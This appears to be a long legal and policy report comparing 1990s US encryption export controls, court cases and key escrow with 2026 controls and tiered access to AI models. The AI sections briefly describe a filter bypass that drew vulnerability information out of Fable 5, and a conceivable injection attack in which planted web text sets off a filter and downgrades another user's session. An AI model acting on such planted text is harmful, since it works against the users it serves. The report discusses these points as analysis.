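The first decision went against Philip Karn, who had sued over the State Department's ruling on his disk. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what the department put on its munitions list, so he considered only Karn's constitutional claims. He assumed for the sake of argument that the code was speech, but ruled for the government because the department was regulating what the disk could do, regardless of the ideas it contained. Karn pointed out that foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet, but Richey refused to weigh this because he thought the spread of cryptography was a foreign-policy matter for the President.

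The export rules covered ciphers but not one-way hash functions, which reduce any piece of data to a short string from which nobody can work back to the original. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, thought the distinction absurd, and to show this he built a cipher called Snuffle around a hash function. Its source code filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish the program, a version of it in English, and his academic paper, though it dropped the requirement for the paper after he sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel in San Francisco found the licensing system unconstitutional, and a Ninth Circuit panel upheld her decision by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999).

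Peter Junger, the Ohio law professor who had kept foreign students out of his course, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The Commerce Department told him that four of the five he submitted needed a licence. A district judge ruled against him because encryption code exists to do a job. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment does protect source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The court did not decide whether the controls were lawful, because national security might still outweigh the speech and the evidence so far didn't settle whether it did.

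| Date | Ruling | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| March 1996 | Karn: Richey upholds the State Department's controls | An appeals court sends the case back in 1997, because encryption has moved to the Commerce Department |
| December 1996 | Bernstein: Patel finds the State Department's licensing unconstitutional | President Clinton has just moved encryption to Commerce, so Bernstein has to challenge new rules |
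| August 1997 | Bernstein: Patel finds the Commerce rules unconstitutional and orders the department not to enforce them against people who publish Snuffle | She suspends the order two weeks later, pending an appeal |
| 1998 | Junger: a district judge upholds the controls | The Sixth Circuit reverses him in April 2000 |
| May 1999 | Bernstein: the Ninth Circuit panel agrees with Patel | The Ninth Circuit withdraws the opinion in September to rehear the case, and never does |
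| April 2000 | Junger: the Sixth Circuit holds that the First Amendment protects source code | The ruling stands, but the two sides settle before any judge applies it to the controls |

When the panel ruled for Bernstein, the Bureau of Industry and Security (1999) told exporters that its controls "remain in full effect", because Patel's order was still on hold. The department then relaxed the rules in January 2000, before any of the three cases was finally resolved. Karn agreed to a dismissal and wrote in *The Applied Cryptography Case*, his web page about the suit, that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted".

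Bernstein carried on because he thought the new rules were still too burdensome, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. In October 2002 the government told Patel that it would not enforce several parts of the rules. She dismissed the case in 2003, but only after the government gave assurances, OODA Loop (2003) reported. Junger said in a comment in LinuxSecurity's *Impact of Bernstein Cryptography Case Dismissal on Software Rights* that he had settled to avoid risking the ruling he had won. He also complained that whenever someone challenged the rules, officials would say they did not intend to enforce them as written, and the court would then dismiss the case.

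### Why a licence to publish is suspect

Judge Betty Fletcher wrote for the majority in Bernstein's appeal. Her argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, so source code is speech.
2. A rule that forbids people to publish speech until an official grants a licence is a prior restraint.
3. Such a rule is constitutional only if officials have clear criteria, must decide within a short fixed time, and answer to a court that can promptly review a refusal.
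4. The encryption rules met none of these conditions, so they were unconstitutional.

Fletcher supported the claim about code with testimony from cryptographers, who use source code much as mathematicians use equations. They can describe a method exactly in code that others can compile and test. The government did not seriously dispute this.

The licensing procedure also supported Bernstein's case. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they judged an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, a standard Fletcher thought little better than no limit at all. They had 90 days to decide or to refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. No court could review the final decision.

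An agency could meet most of these objections by writing better rules. Fletcher stressed that her holding was narrow. She did not rule out all licensing of encryption software, and she accepted that much software is not expressive.

The safeguards apply to licensing systems. To suppress a particular piece of information on national-security grounds, the government has to prove that publication will "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". It did not claim that Snuffle met this standard. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin thought that an article about the hydrogen bomb met it, and barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing the article. The government dropped that case after a newspaper published much the same information.

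### The reply that code does things

Judge T.G. Nelson, who dissented in Bernstein's appeal, thought that encryption source code was more a tool than a form of expression. He argued that most people who download an encryption program want to encrypt something and will never read the code, which takes only a few keystrokes to turn into a working program. He would have treated its export as conduct and let Bernstein challenge the rules only as they applied to his own academic work. Fletcher answered for the majority that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this would hardly entitle the government to license speech.

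Other appeal judges have accepted that code can be speech but applied a weaker test, intermediate scrutiny. A rule passes if it serves an important interest unrelated to the ideas expressed and restricts no more speech than it needs to. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, for posting a program that unscrambles DVDs. They sued under a law against tools that defeat copy protection. The Second Circuit agreed that code can be speech but upheld the ban on posting the program, because the law applied to the program for what it could do. The law required no licence and gave officials no discretion, so Fletcher's objections would not have applied.

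The test is harder for the government to meet when judges examine the evidence. Richey would not ask whether blocking the export of Karn's disk did any good when the code was already abroad. In Junger's case, the Sixth Circuit said the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural", and that its rule will relieve them "in a direct and material way". Under that standard, what foreigners can already get becomes one of the main issues.

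Some judges now require more before they treat code as speech. In the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a company challenged a state law that bars it from giving files for 3D-printing guns to anyone but licensed manufacturers. The judges rejected the argument that all code is speech. They set out a five-factor test for which code qualifies, according to the Richmond Journal of Law & Technology's *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026). Courthouse News reported that the company lost because its complaint gave too little detail about its files. The court refused a rehearing in April, and in August Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates something needs any further sign of expressiveness. Meanwhile, a developer who wants protection for a file in the Third Circuit should be ready to show who reads it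 and what they learn from it.

### Training code, weights and hosted access

If the government required a licence to publish the code for pretraining a large model, a legal challenge would look much like Bernstein's. Researchers write this code in languages that people can read, and others criticise it and teach from it. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how American courts might treat limits on AI, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms. They also think that classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", which the government could defend only by proving direct, immediate and irreparable harm. They reach these conclusions even though they consider such classification sound policy and Scher led the proposal for an international agreement to restrict research on superintelligence.

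A single published training method would rarely meet that standard, because any harm would come only after someone else had spent months and a great deal of money on a training run. Mark and Scher suggest that courts may give research done in companies less protection than research done in universities, but a developer in California or China gets the same help from either.

A flat ban on certain code would have a better chance in court than a licensing scheme. Corley lost his challenge to such a ban, but the program he posted had one main use, which the law already restricted. Training code is used for thousands of harmless models as well as a few worrying ones, so a ban on it would be hard to draw narrowly.

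The government's position is stronger for weights. Mark and Scher argue that nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one, so weights are instructions to a machine, like object code, and probably unprotected. They overstate the precedent when they write that the Ninth Circuit denied protection to object code. Fletcher expressly left that issue open, and the court later withdrew her opinion. A developer could reply that researchers study weights to learn how models work, and that the whole purpose of the weights is to produce language. That might persuade a judge that releasing weights is partly expressive. But most people who download them want to run the model, as Nelson argued about encryption, so a carefully written ban would probably survive.

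A restriction on American model weights would be most vulnerable where judges ask for evidence that it works, because developers could switch to better Chinese weights. That would be a serious problem for the government under the Sixth Circuit's standard, but a judge who reasoned like Richey would not consider it.

When the government orders a company to cut off hosted access to a model, as it did in June 2026, it isn't clear whose speech the order restricts. Mark and Scher doubt that courts will give a model rights of its own, but they expect courts to protect text that a person produces with a model, as with any other tool. They also point out that the Constitution protects readers as well as speakers, although some scholars argue that AI output isn't protected speech at all. If readers are protected, Americans who lost access to Fable 5 had a better claim than foreigners abroad, but the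 government could reply that its order didn't require Anthropic to cut Americans off.

According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Legion LegalTech made a related argument in the lawsuit it later dropped, claiming that Anthropic's models and their answers fall under the exemption for "informational materials" in the emergency-powers law. The essay describes both that exemption and the one for published software as ways of writing First Amendment values into trade law. Judges usually avoid constitutional issues when they can, so they would probably have decided first whether export law covers access to a model.

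A government version of Anthropic's filter would forbid companies to help with pretraining but leave everything else alone. It looks milder than the June order but would be harder to defend in one respect, because it would single out answers by subject, and courts are most suspicious of rules that depend on what someone says. The government's best precedent is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law against giving training or expert advice to foreign groups on an official list of terrorist organisations, even to teach them peaceful ways of settling disputes. The Court applied a stricter test than intermediate scrutiny and still deferred to the government on national security. But it emphasised that the law covered only help given in coordination with listed groups, and did not suggest that Congress could extend the ban to domestic ones. The precedent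 would therefore support a law against helping named foreign laboratories fairly well, but not one against helping a reckless start-up in California.

### When a company refuses

Anthropic's own filter raises no First Amendment issue, because the amendment limits what the government may do. A company that won't answer a question about distributed training is not a censor in the legal sense, just as a publisher who rejects a manuscript is not. If Congress instead required Anthropic to help everyone with frontier work, the company might well claim that the law compelled it to speak.

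The legal position changes if officials force the company to refuse. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, pursue a claim against Maria Vullo, a former New York financial regulator. The NRA said she had pressed insurers to drop the group and had hinted to one that she would overlook its other violations if it did so. The Court held that officials may criticise and persuade, but may not coerce a private company into punishing or suppressing speech on their behalf.

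On the public evidence, a customer blocked by the frontier-development filter could not use this ruling, because Anthropic launched the filter three days before the June order and gave its own reasons for it. Other restrictions come closer to government coercion. The company reopened Fable 5 with a stricter safeguard against misuse after the government had shut the model down, and the NSA reportedly asked AI companies to pause their cryptography research. A request is lawful persuasion unless it is backed by a threat. The bureau chief Jeffrey Kessler said companies had learned what could happen to developers who stayed out of voluntary reviews. That sounds more like a threat, though he was speaking about reviews in general, not about any particular kind of speech.

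Such a case would be hard to bring. The company that received the threat would know most about it but would probably negotiate rather than sue, as Anthropic did in June. Its customers and researchers would have a motive to sue but would have to prove what officials had said in private. In Vullo's case, an insurer's dealings with the regulator were part of a public enforcement action, and the group she had targeted knew it had lost its insurance. A user whose request is refused by a model may never learn that an official wanted the refusal.

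### How long the courts take

A government that wanted a licensing system to survive in court could follow Fletcher's opinion and include clear criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. Mark and Scher think such a system for model releases would be constitutional, but that Congress would have to pass a new law to create it, and that ordinary rule-making may be too slow for AI. Reviewing each release would also take time. If officials used the full 90 days they had under the encryption rules, they would add about half to the best American open-weight model's lag of 177 days, even if they approved every application.

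Developers who sue also face delays. Patel first ruled the licensing system unconstitutional nearly two years after Bernstein sued, and Bernstein's case lasted more than eight years. The gate on Fable 5 was effective for about five months at most. A judge can issue a temporary order within weeks, but a court can quickly suspend an order while the government appeals, as happened with Patel's in 1997.

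The government can also change a rule before a court strikes it down. President Clinton moved control of encryption exports to another department just before Patel's first ruling on the licences, and the Commerce Department relaxed its rules before the full Ninth Circuit could rehear the case. In June 2026 Lutnick withdrew the controls on Anthropic's models a week after Legion sued, but he was also negotiating with the company, so the lawsuit may have had little to do with his decision. Export officials will probably change or withdraw any AI rule that looks likely to lose on appeal. Restrictions that companies choose for themselves, which nobody can challenge under the First Amendment, would then outlast most of the government's.

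## Weaker versions for the restricted

When officials or companies can't keep a technology from people altogether, they can use graded access, which lets everyone have the technology but gives some people a weaker version. This suits most of those who negotiate it, because the seller keeps its customers and the controller keeps the advantage it cares about. It may also restrain people better than a ban, since customers whose product works have less reason to look for another. The United States used graded access for encryption from 1992 to 2000, and leading AI companies now use it for their most capable models.

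### The 40-bit deal

Until 1992 the NSA had effectively stopped American companies from exporting anything that used cryptography, including antivirus software, according to Reason's *Code Words* (1992). On 17 July 1992 the administration of George H. W. Bush reached an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group. Companies could export mass-market programs that encrypted data with RC2 or RC4, two ciphers owned by RSA Data Security, if the keys had no more than 40 bits.

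The 1996 National Academies study lists further conditions. The software had to prevent users from changing the encryption. A program with both ciphers could not run data through one and then the other, as doing so might have made the encryption stronger. The public-key step, in which the two sides agree on a key, could use at most 512 bits. Public keys have to be at least ten times as long as ordinary ones to give the same protection, so 512 bits is weaker than it sounds.

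Critics objected at once. Garfinkel's *NSA allows encryption* quotes one who said that a 40-bit key would create "a false sense of security". The National Academies' committee could find no analysis behind the number 40 and concluded that it was probably a political compromise. Many outsiders assumed that the NSA would accept only what it could easily break. The committee pointed out that anyone who reasons this way has to reject every limit the agency agrees to, which makes any deal impossible.

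The government also set different limits for different customers. Banks could buy encryption of any strength for financial transactions, and foreign branches of American companies could usually get a licence for encryption stronger than 40 bits. Exempting banks made sense when they were the main buyers of encryption, but by the mid-1990s shops and their customers were sending payment details too. The exemption for American companies also caused problems. A multinational told the committee that intruders had broken into its customer-support office in China and apparently copied computer files. Encryption would have limited the damage, but a Chinese company owned the site, so the exemption didn't cover it.

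### Two browsers

Netscape, the leading browser maker of the mid-1990s, sold a boxed version with 128-bit encryption in the United States and Canada. The downloadable version had only 40 bits, because foreigners could download it too. Downloading was so much easier that far more Americans used the weak version than the strong one. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 everywhere with a 40-bit module. American buyers could replace it, but the committee expected many not to bother.

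So a rule aimed at foreigners weakened the security of the people it was supposed to protect. Companies could have avoided this by making a separate product for the home market. The committee found that writing one was fairly cheap, but marketing and supporting two versions cost much more. The weak version also saved little computing power. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) pointed out that encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more work than with a 40-bit one. In the web protocol of the time, the weak mode even started from a 128-bit key, but the software sent 88 of the bits unencrypted, so an eavesdropper had to guess only the other 40.

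### 56 bits in exchange for a promise

At the end of 1996 the Clinton administration issued a rule that let companies export products with 56-bit keys during 1997 and 1998 if they promised to build or market products with key recovery (Federal Register, 1996). Key recovery lets officials with legal authority obtain the key or the decrypted text. Each company had to submit a business plan with milestones. Its permission came up for renewal every six months, and it lost that permission if it had fallen behind. Companies that made no promise were left with the 40-bit limit, and officials could clear products within that limit in seven days.

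The reward soon lost its value. During 1998 the administration eased the 56-bit limit for everyone and retreated from the key-recovery condition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. That July, a small non-profit group showed that it could break 56-bit keys.

### Lotus Notes

Lotus, which made the email and document software Notes, found a way to offer foreign customers more than 40 bits under the existing rules. Its engineer Charlie Kaufman posted the company's explanation to a mailing list (Kaufman (1996), in *Re: Lotus Notes*). The international edition of Notes encrypted each message with a 64-bit key, then encrypted 24 of those bits with a public key from the US government and attached the result to the message. A later Lotus document, quoted in *Re: Silly Shrinkwrapped Encryption* (1998), named the NSA as the holder of the matching private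 key. The NSA could therefore recover 24 bits at once and search for only the other 40, about 17 million (2²⁴) times less work than searching for all 64, as anyone else had to.

Lotus had to stop users from deleting the attachment. The receiving program couldn't decrypt it, but it had the whole 64-bit key and the government's public key, so it could repeat the encryption and compare the results. If they didn't match, the program would not open the message. Someone would have had to alter the software at both ends to defeat the check.

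If an eavesdropper could also repeat the encryption, she could try all 17 million values of the 24 bits until one matched, and then search the remaining 40 bits as the NSA did. To prevent this, Notes mixed random padding into the encryption and sent the padding secretly to the recipient.

Lotus said that it opposed the rules that made this arrangement necessary. Adam Back reverse-engineered the software and found that the government's key was named "Big Brother". He also recalled that a government, he thought Sweden's, had adopted Notes and learned of the arrangement only afterwards. Lotus had published the design, but a buyer who didn't follow cryptography mailing lists could easily miss it.

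### How fast a limit ages

A 56-bit key has 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as many possible values as a 40-bit key, and a 128-bit key has 2⁷² times as many as a 56-bit key. The time needed to try every key is the number of keys divided by the search speed, and on average a searcher finds the right key halfway through. The table gives the time for a full search at two real speeds. The slower is that of the computers that broke a 40-bit Netscape message in 1995, and the faster is that of a machine EFF built in 1998.

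| Key length | Possible keys | At 850,000 keys a second (1995) | At 89 billion keys a second (1998) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 15 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2,700 years | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 690,000 years | 6.6 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²⁵ years | 10²⁰ years |

The 12-second figure slightly understates RC4's strength, because EFF's machine worked only on DES and RC4 takes longer to set up for each key. Blaze and colleagues put such differences at no more than about eight bits of key length, so a 40-bit RC4 key might have lasted as long as 53 minutes.

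Hobbyists and students publicly measured the decline. Most of the figures below are from *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*, a survey by Clayton, a Cambridge computer scientist.

| Date | Key | Who searched, and with what | Time | Keys a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40 bits | Damien Doligez in France, about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days | 850,000 |
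| January 1996 | 40 bits | An MIT student, one $83,000 graphics computer | 8 days | 830,000 |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | Ian Goldberg at Berkeley, about 250 idle machines | 3.5 hours | 28 million |
| June 1997 | 56 bits | Volunteers, up to 14,000 machines in a day | 90 days | 4.8 billion |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | EFF, one machine costing less than $250,000 | 56 hours | 89 billion |
| January 1999 | 56 bits | EFF's machine and a network of volunteers | 22 hours | 199 billion |

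Goldberg (1997), in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*, reported using otherwise idle machines to decrypt a message that read, "This is why you should use a longer key." Even an attacker who had to buy equipment could do so cheaply. Blaze and colleagues estimated that a $400 card with a programmable chip would find a 40-bit key in five hours on average, at eight cents a key over the card's lifetime.

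EFF built its machine to answer officials who claimed that breaking DES would take months on networks worth millions of dollars. The machine was somewhat lucky, finding the right key after checking about a quarter of them. Blaze and colleagues had expected $300,000 of custom chips to find a DES key in three hours on average, but EFF's machine, which cost slightly less, would have averaged 4.7 days. The difference matters little, since someone who waits five days for a company's plans has lost hardly anything. EFF (1999) reported a speed of 240 billion keys a second for the 1999 record, which is close to Clayton's figure for the peak.

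A cap on key length can let well-funded eavesdroppers break encryption while keeping out poorer ones. In 1996 a 56-bit cap still did this fairly well. Blaze and colleagues estimated that an intelligence agency with a $300 million machine could find a key in 12 seconds, while a thief with $10,000 of equipment would need a year and a half. But they expected the thief to need less than a week ten years later. They relied on Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every 18 months, so a key loses one bit of protection in that time. At that rate, computing power would have doubled five times between July 1992 and January 2000, making a 40-bit key at the end of that period about as weak as a 35-bit key at the beginning.

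The public searches sped up far more than Moore's law predicts, because people learned to combine thousands of machines and then designed special chips. The officials who agreed on 40 bits in 1992 could at least have kept pace with Moore's law by raising the cap one bit every 18 months. Instead they left it alone for years, and a limit that may once have let only a few governments read a foreigner's mail came to let any university student do so.

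### What the weak versions left behind

In January 2000 the government let companies export strong encryption, but the weak kind remained in their software. When a browser connects to a website, it sends a list of the ciphers it supports and the server chooses one. Designers had put export-grade ciphers on these lists so that foreign browsers could connect. TLS 1.0, the 1999 web security standard, also included them, only months before the rules were relaxed, and many servers kept accepting them for another 15 years.

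In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controls part of the network, such as a café's wireless router, changes the browser's request so that it appears to ask for export-grade encryption. The server replies with a temporary 512-bit key, the maximum under the 1992 deal. The browser should refuse the key because it asked for strong encryption, but many browsers had a bug that made them accept it. The attacker then works out the private key from the public one. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) puts the cost of this at about $100 in rented computing power. The calculation took hours, but servers tended to reuse the temporary key, so doing it once could expose many visitors.

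On 3 March 2015, 36.7% of the web servers with certificates that browsers trust were vulnerable to FREAK. In *Attack of the week* (2015), the cryptographer Matthew Green found that they included the websites of the NSA, the White House and the tax service, and the FBI's page for public tips. Once operators knew of the flaw, the share fell to 6.5% within a week and to 1.8% a year later. A scan by Royal Holloway, a British university, also counted servers without trusted certificates and found a similar drop, from 26% to under 10% in a week, according to Help Net Security's *Search for vulnerable servers unearths weak, thousands-times repeated RSA keys*.

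Logjam, published later that year, did the same to Diffie-Hellman key exchange. After a week of calculation on one of the large prime numbers that servers use, an attacker can break any connection based on that prime in about a minute. *Imperfect forward secrecy*, the paper that introduced the attack, found 8.4% of the million most popular secure sites vulnerable. Of the vulnerable servers, 82% used the same prime, so one week of calculation was enough to attack most of them.

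DROWN followed in March 2016. It exploited SSL version 2, a 1995 protocol that browsers no longer used but many servers still understood. An attacker records a modern, strongly encrypted connection and sends altered pieces of it to a server in the old protocol's export mode, where only 40 bits of the key are secret. The replies let the attacker work out the key to the recorded connection. The attack also works when the old protocol runs only on a mail server that shares the web server's private key. As a result, 33% of web servers were vulnerable, though only 17% still supported SSL version 2. Nearly four weeks after the announcement, 28% were still vulnerable.

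These figures are for servers that were open to attack, and nobody knows how often attacks happened. Adrian, who worked on Logjam and DROWN, argues that FREAK would never have existed if the government had lifted its rules earlier. That is probably right, but researchers found FREAK 15 years after the rules had gone. Some of the blame belongs to the engineers who copied the weak ciphers into a new standard and the operators who never switched them off.

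### Tiers of AI models

AI companies now grade access in a similar way. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to vetted partners and Fable 5 to the public, with an older model as the fallback. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the company's Astra model could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI therefore planned to open advanced security work first to a small group of testers and then to defenders, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The general public gets a more restricted Astra, and accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a version that refuses even more.

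The line between these tiers goes out of date, as a limit on key length does. The filter bypass that led to the June export order got Fable 5 to point out some software flaws. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, which anyone can download. The company still trained a new filter that blocks this technique more than 99% of the time. Customers may therefore be refused help they could get from an open model, much as American exporters in 1996 could not sell what foreign companies offered.

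Anthropic has proposed four criteria for judging such bypasses, one of which is how far a bypass takes the user beyond what widely available tools can do. A limit defined this way should stay current for longer because it adjusts automatically as open models improve. But someone has to keep testing models and agree on the results, whereas a clerk could check a 40-bit limit with one encrypted message. OpenAI's limit falls somewhere in between. It refers to attacks on hardened systems, which become harder to break into as defenders use the same models, but the company has to judge what counts as hardened.

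Much of the burden again falls on legitimate users. Anthropic deliberately set its filters to stop many requests that are probably harmless, and it admits that the June filter interferes more often with ordinary coding and debugging. OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, even work with no obvious connection to security. Vetting helps people in organisations the company recognises. An independent researcher with an equally good reason for access gets no such help, and is in roughly the same position as the support office in China.

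Weaker hosted models are much less likely to linger than export-grade ciphers, which lasted because they were in millions of copies of software that nobody could recall. The provider can change a filter, replace the fallback or retire an old model overnight, and no customer keeps the previous version. But code that a customer wrote with the weaker model stays in her product, and she may not remember which model helped with which part.

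An attack like FREAK is also conceivable. Because Anthropic's filters also check what a model reads, someone could plant text on a web page to set off a filter and switch another person's session to the weaker model. This would usually be a nuisance, and the provider could fix it centrally once someone noticed. It would be more serious for someone defending a network against an attack in progress.

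The same control lets a provider remove the good version just as quickly. A foreign company with a 40-bit browser in 1996 had poor security, but it could rely on the browser working the next day. Legion LegalTech, the customer that later sued, lost access to Fable 5 the evening Anthropic received the government's letter.

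## Key escrow and guaranteed government access

A cap on key length weakens encryption against anyone with enough computers, so the 40-bit limit eventually exposed foreign customers to students as well as to the NSA. The Clinton administration hoped to avoid this problem with key escrow. Everybody would get a strong cipher, and the government would keep copies of the keys and use them only with legal authority. Lotus Notes gave the NSA part of each foreign customer's key, but escrow would have covered the whole key and applied to Americans too.

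### How the Clipper chip worked

The plan began in 1992, when AT&T announced a device that plugged in between a phone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that officials feared criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip, and the government persuaded AT&T to switch by promising to buy many of the devices. The White House announced the chip in April 1993, and the Commerce Department adopted the system as a voluntary federal standard in February 1994.

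Clipper used Skipjack, an NSA cipher with 80-bit keys, which has about 17 million (2²⁴) times as many possible keys as DES. The NSA kept Skipjack secret and put it in tamper-resistant hardware, because otherwise anyone could have built a version without escrow. With each call, the chip sent a 128-bit "law enforcement access field" that had three parts:

| Part | Bits | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Session key | 80 | The key for this call, encrypted with a "unit key" that belongs to the sending chip alone |
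| Serial number | 32 | Tells investigators which unit key to ask for |
| Checksum | 16 | Lets the receiving chip check that the field is valid |

The chip then encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that all Clipper chips shared. A wiretap worked as follows:

1. The two phones agree on a session key and exchange access fields. Neither chip will decrypt the call until it has received a valid field.
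2. Investigators with a court order record the call and the field, and use the family key to read the serial number.
3. They send the serial number and proof of their authority to two escrow agents, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and an office of the Treasury. Each agent holds one component of the unit key.
4. A special processor combines the components, *K*₁ and *K*₂, by comparing them bit by bit and writing a 1 wherever they differ. The result is the unit key, which unlocks the session key and therefore the call.

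Neither component by itself reveals anything about the unit key, so a corrupt official at one agency could not eavesdrop on anyone. Denning and Smid describe further safeguards in *Key Escrowing Today*. Staff from both agents had to be present when a factory programmed the chips, and investigators had to erase the unit key when their authority to listen expired. Denning had reviewed the system for the government as an outside expert, and Smid managed it at NIST.

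### The government's case

Denning and Smid argued that court-approved wiretaps had been essential against organised crime, drug dealing, corruption and terrorism, and that encryption threatened to make them useless. Police had met very little encryption because it was expensive and awkward to use, but NIST, in *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), pointed out that cheap commercial products were changing that. Escrow also gave users who trusted the government much better protection against everybody else than DES did.

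Critics asked why a criminal would use a cipher that the police could read. NIST replied that the administration wanted to make escrowed devices widespread and affordable. The idea makes sense, since most criminals use whatever phones the shops sell and have to talk to people who do the same. But it works only if escrow becomes the default.

Encryption was slow to cause the feared loss of wiretaps. In 2010, a decade after the export rules fell, American investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. Blaze explains that they adapted, because the unencrypted text usually exists on a computer they can reach. The figures exclude cases in which police didn't seek a wiretap because they expected encryption, and they predate the spread of encrypted messaging apps. Stewart Baker, the NSA's top lawyer when Clipper was announced,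 still thinks the agency was right about the danger but warned of it too early.

### The 16-bit checksum

Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, got a sample of a later escrow device from the NSA, with permission to publish what he found. The device was a card for computers that used the same access field as Clipper. The receiving card didn't know the sender's unit key, so it could verify the checksum but not whether the field contained the right session key.

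A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit string has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, had his own card test random strings until it accepted one. This takes 65,536 tries on average, or about 42 minutes at 38 milliseconds each, and 60 cards running in parallel would need less than 45 seconds. The recipient's card would then accept the forged field and decrypt the message normally, but an investigator would find only random bits where the session key should be.

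The attack was too slow for phone calls, and Denning and Smid noted that AT&T's device gave users no way to test fields. It was practical for email and stored files, though Denning and Smid expected the finished cards to lock up after too many invalid fields. Blaze had warned that an enemy could then disable someone's card by sending it noise, and he preferred a longer checksum. If the field carried only 64 bits of the session key, investigators could quickly search for the other 16, and the freed space would allow a 32-bit checksum. Forging a field on one card would then take about five years.

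So the NSA could have repaired this flaw. Two people who cooperated were harder to stop. The recipient's card could generate and load its own access field, so the sender never had to transmit one.

### Unopened boxes

The plan met opposition from the start. NIST received comments from 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals, and nearly all opposed it, though the sample wasn't random because EFF had collected and forwarded 225 of the comments. The devices also sold poorly outside government. According to a 1993 government memo published by EPIC, a privacy group, officials planned to buy 9,000 of AT&T's devices for about $9 million. Blaze writes in *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, a photo caption on Flickr, that the government was the only major customer and that most of its units sat unopened in storage for more than ten years. No other company made a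 full product with the chip.

NIST had estimated that the escrow system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. If the system had served only the 9,000 phones, the running cost would have been almost $1,800 per phone each year, more than the price of the phone. The NSA published Skipjack in 1998. NIST did not formally withdraw the standard until October 2015, according to its web page for the *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)*.

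### From escrow to key recovery

In July 1996 the administration proposed letting trusted private companies hold the keys, and called this key recovery. Officials marketed it as a service for companies that lost the keys to their own files. They could also use the 56-bit export offer as a reward. Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed a Key Recovery Alliance that October, and membership later passed fifty. Some members were unenthusiastic. Jim Bidzos, whose company RSA Data Security had joined, wrote in the *New York Times* a year later that the FBI's proposal was like handing the government the keys to people's whole lives.

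Eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Diffie, Rivest and Blaze, published the best-known case against key escrow in 1997. They updated it in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, & Trusted Third Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998) and reported that nobody had answered its technical points.

"The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption" (1997) argued that businesses and governments wanted different things. A company may need a spare key to its stored files, but it has no reason to recover the key to a phone call, because the callers can ring again. The government wanted access to calls without the user's knowledge, within two hours, at any time of day. A recovery agent would have to quickly check the identity and court order of an officer from any of more than 17,000 American police agencies.

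The stored keys would also attract thieves and tempt insiders. A well-designed phone destroys its session key when the call ends, so nobody can decrypt a recording afterward. This property is called forward secrecy. Escrow removes it, so someone who stole the keys years later could decrypt recordings of old calls.

Abelson and colleagues deliberately did not weigh these costs against the benefits to the police. They could not point to a large system that had failed, because nobody had built one, but they had evidence that such systems are hard to design, since even the NSA had made a mistake in Clipper. *The GCHQ Protocol and its Problems* described Britain's attempt at a commercial scheme as having the worst features of both secret-key and public-key systems.

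### Why the policy failed

Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, interviewed eleven participants in the dispute from the NSA, the White House, industry and privacy groups. Most thought the decisive factor was industry's fear of losing foreign sales. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, said that everybody understood escrow "wouldn't work if the companies didn't want to make it work." These are only eleven people's memories of events more than twenty years earlier, and one former NSA official disagreed. But the timing fits the majority's explanation, since the European Commission rejected key escrow in October 1997 and support for it in Washington collapsed at about the same time.

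Escrow had four weaknesses. It was voluntary, so the police gained nothing from people who didn't use it. Users had plenty of alternatives. A trade group counted 143 foreign encryption products in June 1993, at least 48 of which used DES. Foreign buyers had little reason to trust a product whose keys the American government could obtain. The stored keys were also a target for attackers. Cryptographers cared most about this last weakness, but Jarvis and Martin conclude that technical criticism played a minor part in the policy's failure. Blaze's attack made the front page of the *New York Times* in 1994, but the policy lasted another three years.

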